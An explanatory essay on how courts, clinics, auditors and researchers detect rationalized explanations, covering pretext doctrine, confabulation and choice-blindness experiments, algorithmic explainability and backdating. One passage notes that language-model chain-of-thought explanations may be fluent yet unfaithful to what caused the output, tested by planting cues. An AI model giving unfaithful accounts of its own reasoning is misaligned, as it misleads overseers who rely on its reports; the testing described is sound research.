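# How courts, clinics and review boards catch rationalized explanations

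## What is a rationalized explanation?

A rationalized explanation is an account of a decision that cites reasons which did not produce it. The person giving the account may know this or may sincerely believe it. The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones introduced the term "rationalization" into psychology in 1908 to describe how people invent reasons when they do not recognize their real motives, and Freud soon applied it to how patients explained their symptoms. Courts, employers, hospitals and journals encounter more ordinary rationalizations because they require people to give reasons and must then decide how far to believe them.

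Suppose a manager interviews an applicant for an accounting job, dislikes him within the first minute and turns him down. On the form, the manager gives the reason as "insufficient experience". The applicant has two years of experience and the advertisement asked for five, so the entry is accurate. But the form alone can't show whether that was why the manager turned him down.

The manager may know that the dislike decided the outcome, in which case the entry is a lie. If the manager disliked the applicant's age, a lawyer would call the missing experience a pretext, the legal term for a stated reason that hides the real one. But the manager may also believe the entry, having looked back on a quick decision and mistaken a convenient, respectable reason for the real one. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons or actions.

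In a variant of this case, the manager reads the CV before the interview, sees the two years, and rejects the applicant for that reason, but writes nothing down until a complaint arrives eight months later. The explanation is true, although it now looks as if it was made up to answer the complaint.

Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant on instinct, without opening the CV, and the applicant lacks the five years of experience that the job reasonably requires. Any colleague reviewing the file would also have rejected the applicant, so the missing experience is a good justification for the decision. The manager could truthfully admit to going on instinct and add that the applicant fell short anyway. The explanation is rationalized if the manager instead claims that the missing experience caused the rejection.

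### Operative and justifying reasons

An operative reason is one that moved the decision-maker, while a justifying reason is one that supports the decision, whether or not it moved anyone. Philosophers usually call these "motivating" and "normative" reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour. The government may have introduced it for that reason, because a few ministers would profit from their stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks, or for both reasons. If both reasons moved the government, an explanation that mentions obesity and leaves out the stock is partly true, which is awkward for anyone checking it.

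Philosophers, however, usually define a motivating reason as something the agent took to count in favour of acting. A manager who recoiled from an applicant's accent may never have thought that accents matter in accounting. The accent explains the rejection, but the manager did not see it as a reason, so philosophers call it an "explanatory" reason instead. The distinction matters less to someone checking the decision, because if the accent made the difference, it was operative whatever the manager thought of it.

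Knowing the actual reason for a decision does not make the decision a good one. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it, which saves him a visit to the doctor. He could report this reason honestly, but it would not justify what he did, because he put the recipients at risk.

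Some institutions need to establish the reason that actually motivated a decision, while others need only a reason that could justify it. American constitutional law contains both standards. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court considered a statute that exempted some cable systems from local franchising if they served buildings under common ownership, but not if the buildings had separate owners. The Federal Communications Commission had told the lower court that it knew of no policy reason for the distinction beyond what one of the judges had suggested. The Supreme Court upheld the statute anyway, holding that any conceivable rational basis was enough and that whether it had actually motivated Congress was "constitutionally irrelevant". Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the test "tantamount to no review at all", since someone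 could think up a supporting reason for almost any statute.

A single event can raise both questions. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), also on FindLaw, plainclothes officers in Washington stopped a truck, ostensibly to warn the driver about traffic violations, and saw crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the violations were a pretext and that courts should ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given. The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that probable cause to believe the driver had broken the traffic code made the stop reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which governs searches and seizures, whatever the officers' motive. But the Court also said that the Equal Protection Clause forbids enforcing the law selectively by race, and a claim of that kind depends on the officer's motive. In *United States v. Virginia*, from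 the same year, the Court required a genuine justification for excluding women from a state military college, not one "invented post hoc in response to litigation", in the words of the summary that NYU Law reproduces.

It makes some sense to look into motive only where the law forbids particular motives. Where almost any motive is acceptable, finding the real one takes a lot of work and changes little. But where the law forbids a motive, a good justification isn't enough to clear the decision, because the forbidden motive may still have produced it. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse when giving Black defendants heavier sentences but never cites it against white defendants. The discrimination is visible only across many cases, since each sentence may rest on a legitimate reason when taken alone.

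### Why a close reading rarely settles the matter

People tend to trust an explanation that is coherent, relevant to the decision and sincere. The manager's two-word entry meets all three criteria even if the manager is confabulating, and its wording would be the same if it were true.

Babic and Cohen give another case, in which a prisoner asks a clerk why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the lack of a diploma was the reason. The facts about the diplomas are correct, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge considered them, and another search of the same files might have turned up volunteering or good behaviour instead.

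It is easy to find accurate facts that seem to justify a decision made for other reasons. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) simulates this using the records of 6,172 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The paper compares the COMPAS labels of "high risk" and "low risk" with labels from artificial systems, one of which simply ranked people by race. A second program then searched for a justification for each label that did not mention race. Each justification could cite at most three facts, such as the charge and the number of earlier convictions, and those facts had to pick out a group that had reoffended significantly more or less often than average in past records. A defendant could check the claim against public data and find it correct, but would not see that the program had tried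 every combination of facts and kept the ones that supported the label.

The program found a defence for 88% of the racist system's decisions, 92% of the COMPAS labels, 92% of the decisions by a system with perfect foresight, and 83% of the labels that the researchers assigned at random. In over 68% of cases, it could have defended either label. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing from one such explanation about how the decision was made.

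Pooling the explanations helped less than one might expect. For each explanation, Zhou and Joachims calculated what share of the people it could have applied to had received the same label. The average was 62% for the racist system and 67% for COMPAS, and they saw no natural threshold that would separate a cover-up from honest simplification. Letting the explanations cite race as well distinguished the systems better, raising the average to 92% for the racist system but only 69% for COMPAS. An auditor could make that comparison from the cases and outcomes, without the official explanations. However, the simulated racist system was about as crude as possible, and a subtler bias would presumably leave a smaller gap.

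Any serious check therefore sets the account against something outside it. For the manager's form there are several candidates:

- The time at which the explanation first appeared, and whether anyone had complained by then.
- Similar cases. Lawyers call these comparators, cases alike in the respect that the stated reason cites. Perhaps the manager hired somebody else with two years' experience.
- Other records, above all a contemporaneous record, which someone made at the time of the decision and before anyone had to defend it. An email to a colleague that afternoon would count.
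- The pattern over many decisions. With enough past hires, a researcher can estimate how much weight experience really carried and compare that with the weight the manager reports. This is judgment analysis.
- Criteria set beforehand. If the firm fixed five years as a minimum before applications opened, the manager had less room to discover its importance afterwards.

### Explaining an algorithm's decision and justifying it

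Lenders, hospitals and courts now use software for decisions of this sort. Often the software is a "black box", a model that derived its own rules from data and is too complicated for anyone to read. Several tools try to explain individual outputs afterwards. One of the best known, LIME, feeds the model altered copies of a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that case.

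Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't mean that the software has intentions. Their example is an imaginary law school that selects students with a neural network, using test scores and college grades. A simple formula that fits the network well for middling applicants implies that someone with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. The tool can fit a new formula for her, but then she and another applicant have different rules, and neither rule reproduces both of their results. If she uses hers to plan next year's application, she may be relying on a rule that nobody applied. Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to read directly wherever possible, and they accept that these can be less accurate. In their invented data, the readable model made 9 mistakes in 150 and the network made 6.

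Part of this argument seems too strong. An explanation can come after the decision and still be true, as the manager's was. Nor do different formulas for two applicants prove that either formula is wrong, since a curved boundary has different slopes in different places. The objection about fit still holds. The tool selects a formula because it agrees with the network's output, but several formulas may agree about equally well, and agreement does not show that the network worked that way. The parole clerk was in much the same position, although LIME can query the system whose decision it explains and the clerk could not.

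Other writers doubt that the person affected by a decision needs to know the operative reason for it. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, argues that a refused borrower wants to know whether the refusal followed the rules of the community. It would be valid to answer that the loan would have been unprofitable, but not that the loan officer had used applications as poker chips and lost. A brain scan of the officer might reveal a genuine cause of the refusal without being any use to the borrower. Gillis and Simons also want justification, not just explanation, to guide how societies govern algorithmic decisions. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen had earlier made a related argument about human officials in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010). As Babic and Cohen describe it, the law seldom requires officials to state the reasons that moved them, as long as they sincerely believe that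 the reasons they state justify the decision.

Babic and Cohen reply that this is not what sincerity means. Someone who turns down a date for being under six feet tall, and a month later is seeing a man of five foot eight, cannot defend the explanation by saying that height is a permissible reason. They concede that judges often cannot report their own motives, a limit psychologists have studied in experiments on self-knowledge, and that it makes no sense to demand it when they can't. But they think this excuse does not apply to algorithms, because designers can choose a model whose workings can be inspected.

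Three years later, writing with Savulescu, Babic and colleagues shifted their emphasis to justification. Readable models are hard to build for images, free text or medical records, so the operative reasons are unavailable for many systems, and they now say that people should ask for a justification instead. They point out that doctors and patients trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works.

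Their own example shows how hard it is to ignore operative reasons. They imagine a kidney queue in which the first fifty places go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the rest go to fifty healthy Black patients in their twenties. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, but allow that someone might try if a fair lottery had produced it. Whether a lottery produced it, though, is a question about how the decision was made. Hadfield reaches the same point when she writes that borrowers want to know that the decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors". If some grounds are forbidden, someone has to find out which grounds the decision was based on.

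Unlike LIME, newer AI systems can give an account in their own words. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chat assistants use such models to answer questions. Many models write out reasoning before the final answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. If a user asks why the model gave its answer, the reply is a self-explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies the operative reasons, meaning what actually caused the output, so a self-explanation can justify an answer very well and still be unfaithful. Babic and Cohen's criticism does not automatically apply to these systems, because a chain of thought comes before the answer and the model may depend on it. But these models learned to write from human prose, which is full of plausible reasons, so we should expect their accounts to be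 fluent and relevant whether or not they are faithful. Researchers therefore test faithfulness from outside, for instance by planting a cue that shifts the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

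## How well do people know their own reasons?

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people can directly observe their own reasons. If they can, an honest manager's form needs little checking. Some psychologists hold that people mostly work out their reasons afterwards, much as an onlooker would, while others think that people often know directly how they decided. Both sides have good experiments, though they have tended to study different kinds of decision.

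Some evidence comes from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In these patients, each half receives only one side of the visual field, and usually only the left half controls speech. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the speaking half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to the other half. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand went to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which the speaking half had not seen, but he explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

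It is hard to know how far this applies to other people. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, accepts that such patients show what people are capable of but denies that they show how often ordinary people rationalize.

### Plausible causes and real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, thought that ordinary people often give rationalized explanations of their own behavior. They proposed that when someone asks us why we did something, we judge which causes would plausibly lead to that sort of action and report one of them, rather than consulting a memory of the process. For example, a woman who enjoyed a party says that she liked the people there. She may have asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody she strongly disliked had come. Her answer may well be correct, but on this theory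 only because the general rule happened to fit her case.

Their clearest test was an experiment Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details. Four were either included in the file or left out: that the applicant was very attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had been in a serious car accident, and that she had spilled a cup of coffee over the interviewer's desk. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her afterwards. Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating.

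Because different readers saw different versions, Nisbett and Bellows could calculate the real effect of each detail. For the coffee spill, they took the average rating from readers whose file included it and subtracted the average from readers whose file did not. They then compared these real effects with the effects that readers reported. The correlation was 0.94 for intelligence, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. It was −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, so on those three ratings the reports were a poor guide to the real effects.

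A second group of women never saw the file and instead answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew that she was attractive. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, and predicted the real effects about as accurately. For intelligence, their guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects, slightly higher than the readers' reports. Both groups presumably did well on intelligence because everyone knows that good credentials suggest it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same common beliefs. They also proposed that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

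In a better-known study, interviewers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand pair, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

Critics have read this study differently. Stafford points out that the shoppers were answering an impossible question, and that it may be rational to give a psychologist an implausible answer and defend it. A 2025 philosophy paper, *Telling Just What We Know*, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she compared the pairs and chose the one that looked finest, without knowing why it looked finest. This distinction seems fair to the shoppers, but it helps an auditor less,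 because an auditor wants to find exactly this sort of cause, such as an accent that makes an applicant seem less competent.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

A bigger problem is that the experimenter finds the cause by comparing people who saw the coffee spill with people who didn't. Each subject belongs to only one of those groups, so can't make the comparison. In their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them inaccessible to the subjects.

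In another of the 1977 studies, students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Hardly any students mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pairs made no difference to about half of the students who gave it. For those students, "My mother uses Tide" may be true, but the averages don't show which students they are.

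Smith and Miller also thought several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that the results might reflect what subjects thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly.

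### Explaining a choice one did not make

Twenty-eight years later, a Swedish group found a way to catch individuals. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick, which works like this:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces. Behind each photograph he has hidden a second card showing the other face.
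2. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides the hidden card towards her, covering the original with his sleeve as his arm moves.
4. She picks up the card, which shows the face she rejected, and he asks her why she chose it.

Each of 120 participants chose between two faces 15 times, and on three of those trials the experimenter swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants objected at once to only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps where they said in a later interview that something had been wrong, they noticed at most 26%. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

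When explaining their choice, some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Those features cannot have been reasons for the original choice, so these explanations can be shown to be false without comparing groups. A few others described the face they had really chosen, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn on the card in front of them. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones. In a follow-up with 80 more participants, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) statistically compared the wording of the two kinds of explanation and found very few differences. An explanation of a choice that never happened reads much like any other, which is also the problem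 with the manager's form.

Johansson and colleagues take seriously the possibility that people also invented their explanations of choices they really had made, but say that their method does not settle it. They claim only that people may sometimes confabulate when they introspect about some decisions. That seems right, because someone explaining a choice she did not make has no true reasons to give. When she invents some, we learn little about whether she could have explained the choice she did make.

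Two early critics, Moore and Haggard, suspected that some participants had noticed the swap and kept quiet. They also doubted that anyone cared much about the faces. Johansson and colleagues replied that many people were astonished when they learned about the swap. Of those who had reported nothing, 84% said they would have noticed a swap if there had been one. The group had also switched jams and teas on supermarket shoppers, who detected no more than a third of the switches.

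The suspicion was still reasonable. Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested it with 64 participants, using a computer instead of a card trick. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen. In eight of the 30 rounds, the computer then showed them the rejected photograph for five seconds before they had to explain their choice. They objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the manipulation and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs. They correctly picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. In the second experiment, 23 people judged black-and-white faces, as in the original study. They objected about as often as the first group but later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass.

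The researchers also measured pupils, which widen when people are surprised. On average, they widened more after swaps than after ordinary rounds, even when people did not report the swap. For swaps that people neither reported nor recognized later, the first experiment found no reliable difference, though it had only 16 such cases, and the second experiment did find one.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people often notice and say nothing. The evidence is strong for the colour photographs but weaker for the faces. A wider pupil shows that the person registered the swap somehow, but she may not have been aware of it, and an earlier team that saw the same pattern attributed it to mental effort. People who picked out swapped pairs afterwards may also not have noticed the swaps at the time. Someone who remembers both the picture she chose and the picture she had to explain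 could work out the mismatch once she knows to look for it. But many participants gave believable reasons for their silence. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who never objected, nine thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply given reasons for the picture in front of them.

If those eight knew about the swap, they were not confabulating, because confabulation is sincere. But their explanations were still rationalized, even though they had nothing to gain by them and were only trying to cooperate.

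The experimenter's apparent competence also affects how many mismatches people report. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which they gave participants hints about how competent the experimenter was. Participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Perhaps they had noticed the mismatches all along and now felt free to say so. They may also have trusted their own memory more once the experimenter seemed capable of a mistake. Either way, the famous 13% figure comes from one procedure and is not a general rate at which people know their own choices.

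### A hundred choices with known weights

The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Across five studies they tested 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how somebody else had chosen.

Each chooser saw 100 pairs of options, either imaginary homes to rent or real films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Choosers were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

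The researchers then estimated the real weights from the choices themselves, which is a form of judgment analysis. In the standard model, a home's value is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the chooser gives it. The computer searches for the weights that best predict which home the person picked in each pair. If someone keeps choosing larger homes despite poor kitchens, the fitted weight on size comes out high. Earlier research had assumed that everyone decides in this way. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts: using a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting only which option is better on an attribute while ignoring by how much. Only 40% of people fitted the standard model without shortcuts.

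For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. These averages somewhat overstate how well people knew their own weights, because about half of the choosers in the home studies relied on one attribute and could get a perfect score just by naming it. Without those choosers, the averages fall to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, which are still high. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

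These numbers alone would not have impressed Nisbett and Wilson, who expected people to be right about obvious factors. So the researchers applied the outsider test, in which each observer saw all of one chooser's choices and earned a bonus for estimating the weights accurately. The choosers had no bonus and still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. These observers had far more information than the women in 1977, who had never seen the applicant's file, so the choosers passed a harder test than the one Nisbett and Wilson had set.

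It is less certain what the choosers knew that the observers didn't. Introspection is the natural explanation, but a chooser might also remember past house-hunting or have a theory about her own tastes. Morris and colleagues doubt that these explain the whole gap, since people with experience renting homes or choosing films did not give more accurate reports. They suggest slipping in a visual cue that shifts people's choices and testing whether people can report the change, much like the planted-cue test for language models.

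The result surprised specialists. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32. None predicted a correlation above 0.80.

However, individuals varied widely around the averages, with some describing their weights almost perfectly and others doing worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured explained the difference, including how much insight people believed they had, so a person's confidence in their self-knowledge is poor evidence that it is accurate.

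### Is there any use in rationalizing?

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization, which has so far looked like a fault, is useful. On this view, a person who rationalizes acts first, then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and finally adopts them. Psychologists are puzzled by the last step. Telling others a flattering story has obvious advantages, but it is less clear why people should come to believe it themselves.

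Cushman points out that much of our behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social convention, which often steer people well without giving them reasons. For example, an infant crawling towards a drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because it believed heights were dangerous, that explanation is false, but it leaves the child with a true belief about heights that it can use in later planning. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a "useful fiction".

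Stafford replies that psychologists have exaggerated how strongly people rationalize. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one of two holiday destinations, and people came to prefer that one. Stafford calculates that the shift was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. In two classic studies from the 1950s, the shifts were about 11% and 13%. These shifts are small, and none of them shows anyone abandoning a belief for its opposite. Cushman could answer that small adjustments add up over a lifetime of decisions, but that answer would need evidence that people who rationalize more go on to plan better.

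Some instincts are also less worth learning from than others. Natural selection shaped the infant's fear of heights, but a manager who recoils from an applicant's accent and then decides that clear speech must matter in accounting has probably learned something false. Cushman accepts that rationalizing sometimes does harm and claims only that it is useful on average. That may be enough for a theory of how the mind evolved, but it doesn't help the applicant. And if Cushman is right that people adopt the reasons they make up, the manager may sincerely apply the new standard to later applicants. Consistent later decisions would then be weak evidence of what decided the first one.

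### When a self-report deserves trust

The two research traditions disagree less about accuracy than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify the real influence correctly when it was noticeable and one of only a few plausible candidates. They accepted that clinicians and stockbrokers could report with some accuracy how they weighted different factors, and attributed this to formal training. Morris and colleagues gave people a table listing every attribute they were supposed to consider, and found that they reported their weights accurately. They did not ask about influences outside the table, such as whether an option was on the left or the right. The same person could accurately describe how much weight she gave to size and traffic without knowing that position had also swayed her.

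A self-report therefore deserves most trust when the decision depended on a few explicit factors. It helps if the person has made the same kind of choice many times, because they then have a settled policy to describe and there is enough data to check the description. It also helps if they have little to defend. Morris and colleagues warn that in choices about other people, we may prefer not to know our biases or not to admit them. But these conditions come from comparing experiments that differed in many ways, and nobody in this literature has varied them one at a time. Morris and colleagues also note that repetition could turn choosing into a habit and make it harder to report.

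The manager's interview meets none of these conditions. It was one meeting with a stranger, in which posture, gaze and tone of voice may have counted for a lot. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people overlook such cues partly because they have few words for them. In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and insisted that his accent, looks and manner had made them dislike him, but the experiment showed the reverse. A manager could make the same mistake in good faith and remember disliking an applicant because of his faults, when the dislike came first. The eight-month delay would make this worse, because Nisbett and Wilson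 expected explanations to become more stereotyped as people forgot what had been in front of them.

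## Does it help to refuse reasons supplied after the decision?

If people lose track of their reasons as time passes, an institution could refuse to consider reasons given after the decision. American courts treat federal agencies roughly this way. A judge reviewing an agency's decision considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. If those are inadequate, the decision fails, even if the agency's lawyers have since thought of good ones.

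The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of Federal Water Service, a holding company for utilities, had proposed several plans to reorganize it. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, was considering them, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares. Under the fourth plan, these shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC agreed that the managers had bought honestly and at a fair price, but it approved the plan only after an amendment made them surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust.

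The Supreme Court read the precedents and found no such principle. The SEC also argued that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization, so their share dealing is dangerous even when each purchase is fair. The Court accepted that the SEC could have set a new standard based on its own experience. But the SEC had not done that in its order, and the Court would not uphold the order for reasons the SEC had not given in it.

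Appeals courts normally uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. The Court treated the SEC differently because Congress had asked the SEC, not judges, to decide what was fair to investors, and a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making that decision for it. The Court did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962) gave the rule its best-known wording. The Interstate Commerce Commission had responded to a union boycott by licensing a new trucking company, without explaining why it did not just order the existing companies to carry the freight. The justices dismissed the explanations government lawyers offered in court as "post hoc rationalizations".

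Suspicion of late reasons became more explicit in an immigration case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (Roberts, 2020). In 2012 the department had created DACA, a programme that let some people who had entered the country illegally as children apply for two years' protection from removal, and about 700,000 did. The department ended the programme in 2017 after the Attorney General advised that it was unlawful. A federal judge found this explanation inadequate, and nine months after the original decision a new Secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo with further reasons.

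Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), an agency in this position can either explain more fully what it was thinking at the time or make a new decision and give new reasons for it. Nielsen had left the old decision in place, but her reasons had little in common with her predecessor's, so the Court disregarded most of them. Chief Justice Roberts added that the rule gives people some confidence that an agency's reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he thought the Court should have judged the decision on Nielsen's memo, which he found reasonable. He saw the rule as a ban on lawyers' arguments, whereas Nielsen was the official with the power to decide.

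### How a court applies the rule

In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Andrew Oldham (2026) applied the rule in an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A doctor had resigned while a hospital was investigating him over an appendectomy in 2009, and the hospital reported the resignation to a national database that the health department runs. In 2023, the doctor asked the department to reconsider the report and sent documents he had obtained in an earlier lawsuit. The department replied that he was "not eligible for additional administrative review".

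Oldham first identified the department's stated reason, which was that the doctor was ineligible. He then checked it against the department's own guidebook. According to the guidebook, people in the doctor's position could expect the department either to affirm its earlier decision or to issue a revised one. The doctor was therefore eligible, and the stated reason was wrong. In court, the department said that it had examined his documents and rejected his request on the merits. Oldham refused to consider this because the department had never told the doctor so. The ruling revived the doctor's lawsuit but left the report in the database.

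Oldham did not find that the department's second account was false, and under the rule he didn't need to find out whether it was. The department's letter to the doctor began "After review of the information available", so someone may well have read the documents.

Cases are harder when an official claims to be explaining an old reason more fully. In July 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the health department, changed the 340B scheme, which gives hospitals serving poor and rural patients a discount on drugs. Under a pilot programme, nine manufacturers could charge these hospitals the full price and refund the difference later. The hospitals sued, arguing that HRSA had ignored what this would cost them. The government responded with a sworn statement from the official in charge of pharmacy affairs, to show that HRSA had considered the costs.

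The First Circuit's *American Hospital Association v. Kennedy* (January 2026) explains why the judges gave the statement no weight. An agency may elaborate on its original reasons, but HRSA's file contained almost no reasons to elaborate on. The most the government could find was a sentence acknowledging that rebates "could fundamentally shift" how the scheme had worked for 30 years. Its lawyers had also told the lower court that HRSA was "currently examining" the hospitals' administrative costs, which suggests that HRSA acted before it had finished examining them. The government later agreed to withdraw the pilot and, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion to Vacate and Remand* (2026), no longer believed that the complete file would change the outcome. The late explanation was probably a rationalization, and the rule kept the court from relying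 on it.

### The English version

English judges leave themselves more discretion over late explanations. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the council had refused to house a family because it decided they had made themselves homeless by leaving Greece. After the family went to court, a housing officer swore that his real reasons were different from those in the council's letter. The Court of Appeal refused to rely on his statement and quashed the decision. It said that late evidence should generally serve for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". An official may correct a writing error or clarify a vague phrase, but may not replace one reason with another. The officer may have been telling the truth about his real reasons, but the council still lost because the law required it to give the family its reasons in the letter.

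In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court said that before accepting late reasons, a judge should consider whether they are consistent with the original ones, whether they were clearly the whole committee's reasons, how long after the decision they were given, and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards to support it. Judges should take particular care with reasons given after a lawsuit has begun.

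English courts can therefore accept a true explanation that an American court would exclude. But their judges must estimate how likely it is that an official has reconstructed the reasons, often from a written statement alone. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that the wording of the statement will not help them much. The delay in giving the reasons and any contradictions are safer evidence than how sincere the official seems.

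### Late additions to an audit file

Auditors may add material to their files late if they label it as late. An auditor who approves a company's accounts must keep a record of the audit team's work. Inspectors may open the file a year or more later, and an auditor who skipped a step will be tempted to fill the gap before they arrive.

The American standard, AS 1215, gives auditors 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the final file. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standard and regulates the auditors of listed companies, cut the limit from 45 days in amendments adopted in 2024 and gave smaller firms an extra year to comply. After the deadline, auditors may not remove anything. They may add documents, but each addition must show the date, who prepared it and why they added it. If the file does not show that the auditors did a piece of work,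 their word alone is not persuasive evidence that they did it, although they may use an oral explanation to clarify something already in writing. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Regents* between elaborating on a reason already given and supplying a new one.

Labelling a late memo is gentler than excluding it, because the memo stays in the file and inspectors can decide how far to believe it. But they need to be able to trust the date. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a case that included altering audit papers before an inspection. In 2021 it fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 because staff had backdated their approvals of audit papers. The firm's software took the date from the user's computer, so staff could backdate an approval by changing the computer's clock.

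### What an outside time stamp changes

Stock options provide unusually good data on how much a trustworthy date matters. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a company's shares cost $30 in March, $20 in April and $35 in June. If the board grants options in June but dates them April, the executive can buy $35 shares for $20, an immediate paper gain of $15 a share.

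A single backdated grant looks like luck, but over thousands of grants, backdating leaves a pattern in which share prices fall before the reported date and rise after it. Researchers had noticed this pattern in the 1990s, but it was also possible that boards made grants just before good news. A change in the law in August 2002 helped to separate the two explanations. Companies had often been able to wait weeks or months before reporting a grant, but now they had to report it to the SEC within two business days, which left little room to pick a date in hindsight.

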